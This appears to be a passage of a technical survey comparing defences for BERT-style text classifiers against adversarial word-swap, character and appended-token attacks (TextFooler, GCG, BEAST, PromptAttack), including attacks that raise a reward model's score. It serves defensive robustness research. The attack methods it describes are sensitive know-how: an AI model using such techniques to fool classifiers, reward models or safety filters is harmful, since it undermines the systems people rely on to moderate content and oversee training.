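A large language model that isn't told the correct topic has to infer it from the text in order to write a sentence that BERT will classify correctly. The large model has therefore done most of the classification before BERT receives the new sentence. BERT only has to recover the topic from the new wording, and it sometimes gets it wrong.

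Asking the large model for the label would also be cheaper than asking it to rewrite the text, because a label takes one word and a full rewrite of an IMDB review takes a couple of hundred. A small classifier saves money if it handles most texts alone, but not if a large model has to rewrite every text first.

No published study appears to compare rewriting attacked texts for BERT with labelling them directly, using the same large model and the same texts for both. In a test on a fixed set of attacked texts, direct labelling would probably do well, because texts tailored to fool BERT often fail to fool a different model.

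However, large models are vulnerable to attacks aimed at them. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) notes that they can classify accurately without training on the task, and presents an attack on models used this way. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 labelled 97.7% of clean SST-2 sentences correctly, more than the BERT classifiers in most of these studies, but only 43.0% under PromptAttack.

Those tests come closest to the missing comparison because they have a large model label texts both directly and after a rewrite. The rewrite helped a lot. But PromptAttack had aimed its texts at direct labelling, so the two-step version was tested only on a fixed set of texts.

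A small classifier could still be useful in some cases. GPT-3.5 was right on only 66% to 72% of clean sentence pairs from MNLI and QNLI (a test of whether a passage answers a question), and a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn distinctions that a short prompt does not convey. These could include a company's own categories or the journalists' judgements in the rumour data. An attacker might also find it harder to fool two different models than one. To test whether the classifier helps, researchers would need to have the large model label texts directly as well as rewrite them. Labelling 1,000 ready-made adversarial texts takes 1,000 short calls.

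## Repair inside the classifier: DiffuseDef, PURE and SHIELD

DiffuseDef, PURE and SHIELD keep the input text and change how the network processes it, whereas the repair systems described so far give the classifier a different text to label. DiffuseDef removes noise from the vectors that BERT computes, PURE subtracts the direction those vectors have most in common, and SHIELD replaces the last layer with several randomly weighted ones.

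DiffuseDef has by far the best published results of the three. Under live attack with K = 50, it kept BERT's accuracy above 80% on AG News and IMDB, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean text. PURE's gains are smaller, and a later test of SHIELD found almost no gain.

### How DiffuseDef works

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise a little at a time. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the *hidden state*, the set of vectors (one per word piece) that BERT passes to its output layer.

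They first train BERT as a classifier, usually with adversarial training. Then they freeze it and insert a small extra network, the diffusion layer, just before the output layer. To train this layer, they take the hidden state *h* of an unaltered text and add random noise *ε*, which gets stronger with the step number *t*:

*h*ₜ = √*ᾱ*ₜ · *h* + √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) · *ε*

Here *α*ₜ = 1 − *β*ₜ, *ᾱ*ₜ is the product of all the *α*s up to step *t*, and *β* rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Given *h*ₜ and *t*, the diffusion layer has to predict the noise. Training minimises its squared error:

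*L* = E‖*ε* − *ε*θ(*h*ₜ, *t*)‖²

This stage needs no adversarial texts.

When a text arrives, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of its hidden state and adds one step's worth of noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.01. It then treats each copy as if it were at step 5 and works back to step 0:

*h*ₜ₋₁ = (1/√*α*ₜ) · [*h*ₜ − (1 − *α*ₜ)/√(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) · *ε*θ(*h*ₜ, *t*)] + √*β*ₜ · *z*

Each denoising step subtracts part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise *z*. DiffuseDef averages the ten results, and the output layer classifies the average. Because DiffuseDef runs five denoising steps after only one step of adding noise, the diffusion layer can remove more than was added, which might include part of the attack's effect.

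Image defences, by contrast, use diffusion to add noise much larger than the attacker's changes, to wash those changes out, according to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). Low noise may be a weakness. *Beyond Classification* (2025), an image study, found that low-noise denoising preserved performance but did not protect against every type of attack, and that an attack aimed at the diffusion process could get round it.

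### Accuracy and queries under attack

Li, Zhou and colleagues used the limits of the 2021 benchmark and attacked 1,000 texts per dataset. The DiffuseDef results in the table are for models trained adversarially with FreeLB++. The third dataset, QNLI, pairs passages with questions.

| Dataset and system | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler's average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
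| AG News, BERT | 94.4% | 10.2% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 348 |
| AG News, FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 44.6% | 426 |
| AG News, DiffuseDef | 94.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 877 |
| IMDB, BERT | 93.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 10.5% | 540 |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 94.3% | 44.2% | 39.6% | 40.6% | 784 |
| IMDB, DiffuseDef | 94.4% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 84.0% | 3,174 |
| QNLI, BERT | 90.8% | 21.5% | 15.5% | 13.3% | 195 |
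| QNLI, FreeLB++ | 90.3% | 45.6% | 40.2% | 30.5% | 253 |
| QNLI, DiffuseDef | 90.3% | 66.7% | 65.3% | 64.4% | 485 |

DiffuseDef also helped when built on RSMI, a defence that already uses random noise and masking. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 52.6% to 82.7% on AG News and from 60.0% to 80.9% on IMDB.

DiffuseDef's query counts are less impressive than they look. Li, Zhou and colleagues write that attacks on DiffuseDef need at least twice as many queries as attacks on other methods, but attacks on RSMI alone already took 2,840 queries on IMDB. If the averages include failed attacks, part of the increase also reflects the higher failure rate, because a failing attack continues until it runs out of words or queries.

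### What the parts contribute

The ablation on AG News removes one part at a time:

| Version | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DiffuseDef | 84.5% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| Without adversarial training | 80.3% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| Without averaging | 64.2% | 65.8% | 54.9% |
| Without denoising | 57.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% |

Adversarial training matters little here. Denoising with averaging raised an ordinary BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.2% to 80.3%. Denoising and averaging are each much less effective alone. Adding noise and averaging without denoising gains only about two points over FreeLB++.

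The combination's success is hard to explain. With ten copies, accuracy stayed roughly level however many denoising steps DiffuseDef took, even though a single step subtracts only 0.01 times the predicted noise. That should hardly move the hidden state unless the predictions are far larger than the noise used in training. Even the full procedure brings the hidden states of attacked texts only slightly closer to those of their originals, reducing the average distance from 12.5 to 10.7.

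Some of the protection may instead come from confusing the attacker. Li, Zhou and colleagues themselves write that random hidden states make it harder to find vulnerable words. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) suggests fixing the random seed in image defences as a simple check of how much protection remains. DiffuseDef's published tests do not include this check.

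Attacks that use the network's gradients were more effective against DiffuseDef. On IMDB, it kept 50.3% accuracy under T-PGD and 28.2% under SemAttack, compared with 82.1% under TextFooler. FreeLB++ kept only 15.5% under T-PGD and 3.4% under SemAttack. Li, Zhou and colleagues do not describe adapting either attack to the random noise. As with the masking systems, Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published attack that backpropagates through the denoiser, although such attacks exist for image purifiers.

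DiffuseDef takes little computation for a method that averages over copies. It needs about twice BERT's computation with one denoising step and about six times with five. RanMASK and SAFER need ten times BERT's computation for ten copies, because they run the whole network on each one.

### PURE: subtracting the main direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, use no noise-removing network. Their method, PURE, puts the vectors of a text's word pieces into a matrix *X*, one row per piece. It finds *v*₁, the direction along which the rows are largest overall (the first principal component), and subtracts each row's share of it:

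*X* ← *X* − (*Xv*₁)*v*₁ᵀ

For example, if three word pieces have the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), the main direction is (1, 0). Subtracting each vector's component in that direction leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), which removes the shared 3 and keeps only the differences. PURE then combines the resulting vectors into one vector for the text by applying a form of attention without trainable weights and then averaging.

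Wang and colleagues give a geometric reason why removing the main direction might weaken an attack. Common words such as "the" tend to line up with it, which they think gives attackers a predictable direction to exploit. Once it is gone, the vectors spread more evenly, so there should be fewer places where a small change crosses the decision boundary. Removing the main direction also discards some information about the label.

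They tested PURE with BERT on eight datasets, against nine other defences on the first six and two on the last two.

| Dataset | Clean, BERT | Clean, PURE | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, PURE | TextFooler, best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.1% | 90.9% | 6.3% | 30.4% | 18.1% |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6% | 85.6% | 5.4% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| CR (customer reviews) | 92.3% | 88.8% | 4.0% | 37.2% | 15.2% |
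| SUBJ (opinion or fact) | 97.4% | 96.8% | 25.3% | 67.9% | 50.3% |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 84.4% | 82.2% | 2.3% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| SICK (does one sentence imply another) | 86.9% | 84.3% | 20.8% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 61.5% | 59.6% | 3.7% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| CSQA (general common sense) | 57.2% | 56.0% | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.8% |

PURE leads on seven of the eight datasets, and the defence that beat it on MRPC had a clean accuracy of only 73.0%. But TextFooler still reduced accuracy to below 40% on every dataset except SUBJ. DiffuseDef was tested on different datasets, so the two sets of scores are weak evidence of which method is better.

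The subtraction explains only part of the gain. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with the subtraction alone, 16.1% with the attention step alone and 30.4% with both. Randomness matters here too. PURE finds the main direction with a fast approximate method that starts from random numbers. With an exact calculation, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, barely above ordinary BERT. Wang and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes attacks harder to craft, the same concern as with DiffuseDef.

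PURE did less for Qwen2.5, a more recent model that generates text. On SST-2, removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but did nothing against TextBugger or PWWS. Removing three raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. Removing five added only half a point more and cut clean accuracy from the unmodified model's 93.5% to 87.6%. All the models tested had under a billion parameters, so it is unknown whether PURE helps the much larger ones in use now.

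Wang and colleagues fine-tune the whole network with PURE's subtraction in place, so a defender needs access to the classifier's weights and can't simply switch PURE on in a finished classifier. PURE adds little time, with training taking about 1.2 times as long as usual and running the classifier about 1.1 times as long.

### SHIELD: a last layer that keeps changing

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, a paper published in its final form in 2022, set out to confuse the attacker. TextFooler and most other attacks compare hundreds of responses and assume that they all come from the same model. SHIELD breaks that assumption by replacing the last layer with five small networks, called heads, and freezing everything before them. If head *j* gives the scores *y*ⱼ, the combined score is

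*ŷ* = ⅕ Σⱼ *α*ⱼ*w*ⱼ*y*ⱼ, with *α* = softmax((*w* + *g*)/*τ*)

The weights *w* depend on the text, and *g* is random noise. The temperature *τ* controls how evenly the weight is spread across the heads. When *τ* is small, nearly all the weight falls on one head, and changing a word may shift it to another. TextFooler may therefore rank the words using one head's scores and choose replacements using another's. Training also rewards the heads for relying on different features of the text.

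Le and colleagues report average relative gains in accuracy of 15% to 70% across 14 attacks. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy rose from 27% to 36%, which counts as a 33% gain. SHIELD did best on clickbait headlines, where BERT's average accuracy rose from 65% to 88%.

Gupta and colleagues later included SHIELD in their tests of ATINTER. Both teams used BERT and the MR film reviews, so their results should be similar:

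| Attack on MR | Le and colleagues, BERT | With SHIELD | Gupta and colleagues, BERT | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8% | 26% | 10.7% | 12.1% |
| PWWS | 14% | 35% | 18.7% | 18.2% |
| TextBugger | 28% | 37% | 37.3% | 22.3% |
| BAE | 38% | 46% | 38.4% | 27.4% |
| DeepWordBug | 27% | 42% | 22.3% | 18.7% |

SHIELD helped against all five attacks in the original tests, but in the retest it helped only against TextFooler, and by just 1.4 points. On AG News, the average gain in the retest was 1.2 points. The two teams score attacks slightly differently, but not by enough to explain the gap between their results.

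The temperature is the most likely cause. Both teams tried the same four values. Le and colleagues chose the one that made SHIELD most resistant to TextFooler and DeepWordBug on validation data, while Gupta and colleagues chose the one that best preserved clean accuracy, and found SHIELD very sensitive to the choice. But this does not explain the difference in clean accuracy. Le and colleagues report no loss on clean film reviews, whereas BERT lost two points in the retest, even though Gupta and colleagues chose the temperature to avoid that. Defenders should probably repeat the test on their own data before counting on the original gains.

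### Repairing an input or changing a model

Gupta and colleagues' formula for repair keeps the classifier's weights fixed and transforms the text. It can also apply one stage later, with a function that transforms the hidden state instead. DiffuseDef fits this version well, since the encoder and output layer stay frozen while the diffusion layer trains, and a defender could remove that layer to get the old classifier back. On an adversarially trained BERT, DiffuseDef combines two defences, but the 80.3% it reaches without that training shows that the repair step can provide most of the protection.

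SHIELD leaves the hidden state unchanged and learns a new way of labelling it, which is why Gupta and colleagues group it with the methods that retrain the classifier. PURE falls between repair and retraining because it alters each text's representation at the time of use but also changes the weights. Wang and colleagues do not report results for the subtraction without fine-tuning.

Image researchers classify defences differently. Croce and colleagues separate defences that purify the input from those that adapt the model, and they put changes to a network's internal values in the second group. Under that scheme, even DiffuseDef would count as model adaptation.

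Whatever the label, their results are a warning about this kind of defence. They attacked nine image defences with full knowledge of how each worked, and all nine had overstated their robustness. One resembles the methods here, since it corrects a network's internal values at each layer, using principal components or a small auxiliary network. Its reported accuracy under attack was 34.5%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 5.6%. (It keeps the leading components, whereas PURE throws the first one away, so the result does not carry over directly.)

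### No corrected text to check

DiffuseDef, PURE and SHIELD output only a label and its probabilities, whereas a rewriting system outputs a cleaned text that a moderator can compare with the original. If the rewriter has changed "hate" to "love", the moderator can see why the label changed and overrule it. The cleaned text can also be sent to a different classifier or a search index.

DiffuseDef does allow a partial substitute. Li, Zhou and colleagues fed its hidden states into the part of BERT that predicts words, to see what text they corresponded to. In a news item about an apology by Manchester United, an attack had changed one "United" to "Nations", which changed the predicted label from Sports to World. After three denoising steps the label was Sports again, but the decoded text still had "manchester s" where the club's name should be. "United" came back only at step five. By then "forced"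 and "embarrassing" had both become "the", although the attack hadn't changed either word.

A moderator would learn something from such a readout but could not treat it as a corrected message. A simpler safeguard would be to record the classifier's label with and without the diffusion layer and send disagreements to a person. That would show where the repair had changed the label, but not which words caused the change.

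Repair inside the classifier produces no rewritten text, so nobody can mistake a machine's rewording for what the writer said. The lack of text may be acceptable for a spam filter, which only needs a label. It is harder to accept when someone appeals against the removal of a post, because the moderator then has to explain a decision based on a few thousand numbers.

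## Adversarial training: changing the weights instead of the input

Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label attacked texts correctly and leaves the incoming text unchanged. FreeLB++, the best form in the 2021 benchmark of Li and colleagues, raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 51.5% on AG News and from 10.3% to 45.3% on IMDB, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. The trained classifier runs as fast as before. The main weakness is that training against one kind of attack often protects much less against another.

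### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the classifier's average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case error small:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*θ(*X* + δ), *y*)]

*X* contains the word vectors of a training text, and *y* is its label. *L* is the error of the classifier *f*θ, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to *y*. δ is the disturbance to the word vectors, and ε is its maximum length. E averages over the training texts. The inner maximum corresponds to an attacker who picks the most damaging δ, and the outer minimum to a defender who picks weights that limit the damage.

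Against a word-substitution attack, the maximum should be taken over all texts that any combination of allowed swaps can produce. There are far too many combinations to check, so in practice adversarial training replaces the true worst case with something that takes less computation to find.

### Cheaper substitutes for the worst case

The simplest method, adversarial data augmentation, runs an attack once against the ordinary classifier, adds the altered texts to the training set with their correct labels, and retrains. Dong and colleagues compared this method with repair. Because the altered texts target the old weights, they don't cover new weak points that retraining may create.

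A defender can instead attack the model again after every round of training. This keeps the adversarial examples up to date but takes a lot of computation. Attacking the 120,000 AG News training texts once would take about 43 million queries at TextFooler's average of 357 queries per text.

Gradient methods avoid the search by disturbing the word vectors directly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient *g*, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The disturbed vectors usually match no real word, but that doesn't matter for training. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, explain why this works better than adding random noise. For a small disturbance,

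*L*(*X* + δ) ≈ *L*(*X*) + ⟨*g*, δ⟩

and the last term is large only if δ points roughly along *g*. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. BERT represents a text of 50 word pieces with 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers, so the cosine between random noise and the gradient is typically about 1/√38,400, or 0.005. Noise therefore changes the error about 200 times less than a gradient step of the same length, and it lowers the error as often as it raises it.

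### One FreeLB++ update

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial training to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than security. Adversarial training can lower the clean accuracy of image classifiers by ten percentage points or more, but it seemed to help language models. FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

Li and colleagues turned the method into a defence by removing the limit ε and taking more steps. This is how one FreeLB++ update would treat "The soup was excellent and the staff were friendly", with the label "positive" (the probabilities are illustrative, and a real update handles a batch of texts at once):

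1. The program looks up the word vectors *X* and adds a small random disturbance δ₀.
2. It runs the classifier on *X* + δ₀. If "positive" gets a probability of 0.97, the error is 0.03.
3. A backward pass gives two gradients, one for the weights and one for the disturbance. The program adds 1/*T* of the weight gradient to a running total, where *T* is the planned number of steps, but leaves the weights unchanged for now.
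4. It moves the disturbance a distance α in the direction that raises the error: δₜ = δₜ₋₁ + α*g*/‖*g*‖.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken *T* steps. The probability of "positive" might fall to 0.90, then 0.70, then 0.40, by which point the error is 0.92.
6. It changes the weights once, using the running total, so that the error falls at all the disturbed points it has visited.

The original FreeLB also shrinks δ in step 4 whenever its length exceeds ε. The "free" in the name refers to the weight gradients in step 3. An older method, projected gradient descent (PGD), passes through the same points but uses only the last one to update the weights. FreeLB uses all of them, which is like training on a batch *T* times as large.

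Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, which is as much as ordinary training needs for a whole update. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, so training took roughly 30 and 10 times as much computation as usual.

### Why a larger disturbance helped

Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can move word vectors freely is strictly stronger than one who must choose real words, but this holds only if the vectors can move as far as a word swap would move them. TextFooler accepts substitutes with a cosine similarity as low as 0.7, and two vectors of length one with that similarity are 0.77 apart. FreeLB typically used a limit of about 0.01 for the whole text. The comparison is rough because TextFooler measures similarity in a different table of vectors from BERT's, but that difference is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 80 times.

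Li and colleagues varied the limit on AG News:

| Limit ε | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-ATTACK | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

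A limit of 1 gave the same results as no limit, presumably because the disturbance never grew that long. Each step adds at most α to its length, so without a limit the number of steps controls how long it can grow. Accuracy under attack was highest at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a limit, while clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps for both. Li and colleagues suggest that after too many steps the disturbed vectors no longer resemble the original text, so training on them harms the classifier.

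They also write that a larger limit improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. This is true of PGD, apart from a negligible dip in clean accuracy at the end of the range, but FreeLB improved only against TextFooler. With no limit, FreeLB did slightly worse against BERT-ATTACK than with the smallest limit, and lost half a point of clean accuracy.

A later test supports the view that the original FreeLB used perturbations that were too small. When Li, Song and Qiu attacked it using TextFooler with 50 candidates per word, its accuracy fell to 20.1% on AG News and 7.3% on IMDB. Undefended BERT fell to 19.4% and 2.8%, respectively.

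### How this differs from repair

| | Adversarial training | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| When the defender pays | Once, before use | With every text, or every flagged text |
| Access to the classifier | Its weights, plus labelled training texts | Sometimes only its output |
| Knowledge of the attack | The attack itself for data augmentation; none for gradient methods | None for random masking; recorded attacks for ATINTER and RAPID |
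| Clean inputs | New weights may change the label of any text | Rewording may spoil a text, and a detector may raise false alarms |
| A correction to inspect | None | A rewritten text, unless the repair happens inside the network |

For a busy service, adversarial training usually takes less total compute than purification. If a defender trains on AG News for three passes through the data, taking 30 steps instead of one adds about 10 million forward and backward passes. This is equivalent to about 31 million forward passes, because a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward one. Purification with ten copies adds 19 forward passes per text, so it exceeds the extra training compute after about 1.6 million texts. A large mail service would handle that many very quickly, but a small forum might never do so.

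Li, Song and Qiu object that adversarial training often assumes the defender has the attacker's list of candidate words, which a real defender would not have. The objection applies to data augmentation and to methods that train on sets of synonyms, but not to FreeLB++, which needs no such list. Some repair systems also depend on a known attack, as ATINTER's weak results on misspellings showed.

How much adversarial training harms performance on clean inputs depends on which errors matter. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, retrained BERT to recognise altered spam text messages. Its accuracy on clean messages fell only from 99.33% to 98.93%, but the share of legitimate messages it flagged as spam nearly tripled, from 0.30% to 0.82%. If one message in 20 is spam, about 95% of the messages flagged by the original classifier are spam, compared with 86% for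 the retrained one.

As with DiffuseDef, a moderator who wants to check a decision gets only a label and no corrected text.

### What the 2021 benchmark held equal

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences, including their own FreeLB++, using BERT and 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Every attack had the same limits on candidates, queries and changed words. Each altered text had to have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.

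Attackers and defenders were given different synonym lists, built from different tables of word vectors. But about 70% of the words in the defenders' lists also appeared in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers had 73% of the same synonyms. Defences that combine predictions over several copies of a text had to return averaged scores instead of votes.

The table shows eight of the eleven. DNE and ASCC train on the region of vector space between a word and its synonyms, an approach related to the interval methods that yield proofs. SAFER and RanMASK are certified methods.

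| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-ATTACK | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
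| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

FreeLB++ leads clearly against TextFooler on both datasets, and also against TextBugger. Against BERT-ATTACK, it came seventh of the eleven on AG News, and its lead over SAFER on IMDB is only 1.4 points, well within the margin of error for 1,000 texts. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe it as winning by a large margin against every attack on IMDB. The TextFooler result held up when another team, Li, Zhou and colleagues, retested FreeLB++ for DiffuseDef. It kept 54.7% accuracy on AG News and 44.2% on IMDB.

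Data augmentation surprisingly beat the original FreeLB against TextFooler on AG News, but it gave almost no protection against BERT-ATTACK on IMDB. IMDB reviews are much longer than news items, so a fixed set of attacked texts covers far less of what an attacker could try.

### Why earlier comparisons had misled

Some earlier papers let the defender train on the same synonyms the attacker would use. When Li and colleagues allowed this, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC, and by about 15 points for SAFER. A defender who doesn't know which synonyms the attacker will use can't rely on these gains.

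Voting distorted the comparison even more, because it hides the scores that TextFooler relies on. SAFER kept 31.8% when it returned averaged scores and 78.6% when it returned votes. The higher figure would have put it far ahead of FreeLB++, but Li and colleagues treat it as a sign that the field lacked good attacks on voting systems.

Adversarial training looked like a weak defence because researchers had mostly tested it with the small perturbations that work well for accuracy on unaltered text.

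### Larger models, stronger attacks

All these results come from BERT-sized networks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied classifiers from two model families. Ten came from the openly documented Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the others came from the more recent Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

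The classifiers' six tasks were to decide whether an email was spam, whether an IMDB review was positive, which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. Howe and colleagues trained each model on up to 20,000 examples per task.

The attacks differ from TextFooler in an important way, because they leave the original words alone and add nonsense at the end. One email about a failed data download acquired a tail that included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The label should not change, but no reader would miss the tampering. The three attacks were:

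- GCG, which uses the classifier's gradients to improve a ten-token ending over many rounds
- BEAST, which builds a 25-token ending one token at a time and keeps the seven best versions at each stage
- RandomToken, which tries random ten-token endings, up to 1,280 of them in the main tests

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on IMDB and on harmlessness, but not on spam.

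Howe and colleagues then used the repeated form of adversarial training. In each round they attacked 200 texts with GCG, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They chose recent and difficult attacks more often, and raised the number of GCG iterations from 8 to 64 during training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and clean accuracy mostly held steady or improved.

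Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they still needed more computation. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the computation per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, so an average round for the largest took about as much computation as 25 complete runs of the smallest.

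Howe and colleagues measured how much computation GCG needs to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph of attack computation against training computation, with logarithmic axes, the slope was below one for every Pythia model they studied. If the defender doubles the computation used for training, the attacker can therefore keep the same success rate without doubling theirs. At a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender used 100 times as much computation, the attacker would need only 10 times as much.

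The slope describes how the required computation grows, but even a small initial amount of adversarial training helps the defender a lot. On the spam task, GCG succeeded half the time when it used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation on one email. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The attacker has to repeat the computation for every email, so ten attempts use as much as that whole defence.

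Attackers also needed more compute to offset each unit of compute used for adversarial training when the model was larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could therefore win in the long run if this trend continues, but they are extrapolating from models that are small by current standards. They also point out that generating training examples with GCG takes a lot of compute. Perturbing the network's internal vectors takes less and might improve the defender's position, though they did not test it.

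### Attacks the training did not include

In the same study, training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. When GCG inserted its nonsense nine tenths of the way through the prompt, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted nonsense at the start of the prompt, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model. Some of the protection evidently depended on the nonsense being at the end.

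Salman and colleagues used spam messages to test whether robustness to some attacks transfers to others. They trained BERT on two attacks, one inserting visible characters and the other invisible ones, and tested it on seven others. On five of those, which also edit ordinary characters, it was at most 2.3 points less accurate than a BERT trained on all kinds of attack. The gap was 19.8 points for homoglyphs, letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. They conclude that robustness transfers almost perfectly within a family of attacks but poorly outside it.

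The undefended scores make that conclusion less convincing:

| Attack not used in the limited training | Undefended BERT | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all attacks | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 50% |
| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 66% |

BERT already resisted added spaces, so there was little room for improvement, and training on two attacks achieved only half of the possible gain. For homoglyphs, it achieved two thirds, but the remaining gap is still more serious in practice because a fifth of the altered spam gets through. A simple repair step that maps look-alike letters back to ordinary ones would probably close most of that gap without retraining.

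Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, found a similar contrast in a classifier built on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT. They trained it on four kinds of attack, including direct commands to choose a label and character noise such as typos and look-alike letters. New kinds of inserted sentence then succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 33% against a classifier trained on the same number of unaltered examples. Character edits still turned 20% of its correct answers into wrong ones, down from 25%, even though its training data included similar edits.

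Cohen and colleagues suggest that character edits cause trouble because replacing a letter can make the model split a word into entirely different tokens, whose vectors are not near the original ones. A method like FreeLB++, which searches near the original vectors, may never get close to the new ones. They therefore built a separate version of their method that uses gradients to choose actual character edits.

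The most detailed recent evidence on word swaps comes from models that score texts instead of labelling them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) includes an experiment on a reward model, which rates chatbot answers so that developers can train the chatbot on the ratings. Most of the attacks edited a worse answer to make it outscore a better one. The inserted-sentence attack instead added an unrelated sentence to an answer to raise its score. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

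| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On disturbed word vectors | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| On all four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

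Training on simple character and word edits helped against gradient-guided swaps, and training on the swaps helped against the edits. Neither helped much against inserted sentences, which needed their own training. Combining all four training methods gave the best or equal-best result against three of the four attacks and lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks only from 63.3 to 62.9. Disturbing the word vectors gave weak protection against edits, but Tamber and colleagues took only one gradient step, whereas FreeLB++ takes 10 to 30.

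The language-model swaps most resemble BAE and BERT-ATTACK, and no training brought their success rate below 96%. Combined training made them harder, raising the average number of editing steps from 49 to 83. The attack could take up to 512 steps, and a text edited that heavily may no longer mean the same thing, so we can infer little from the 97% success rate about swaps that a reader would accept. Tamber and colleagues chose the high limit because lower ones can make a model look more robust than it is.

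Khan and Akhil P found that an average unseen attack string succeeded against their adversarially trained classifier 5% of the time. When the attacker could try 34 such strings on each text and keep the best, the success rate rose to 58%.

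## Certified robustness: proving that allowed changes cannot flip the label

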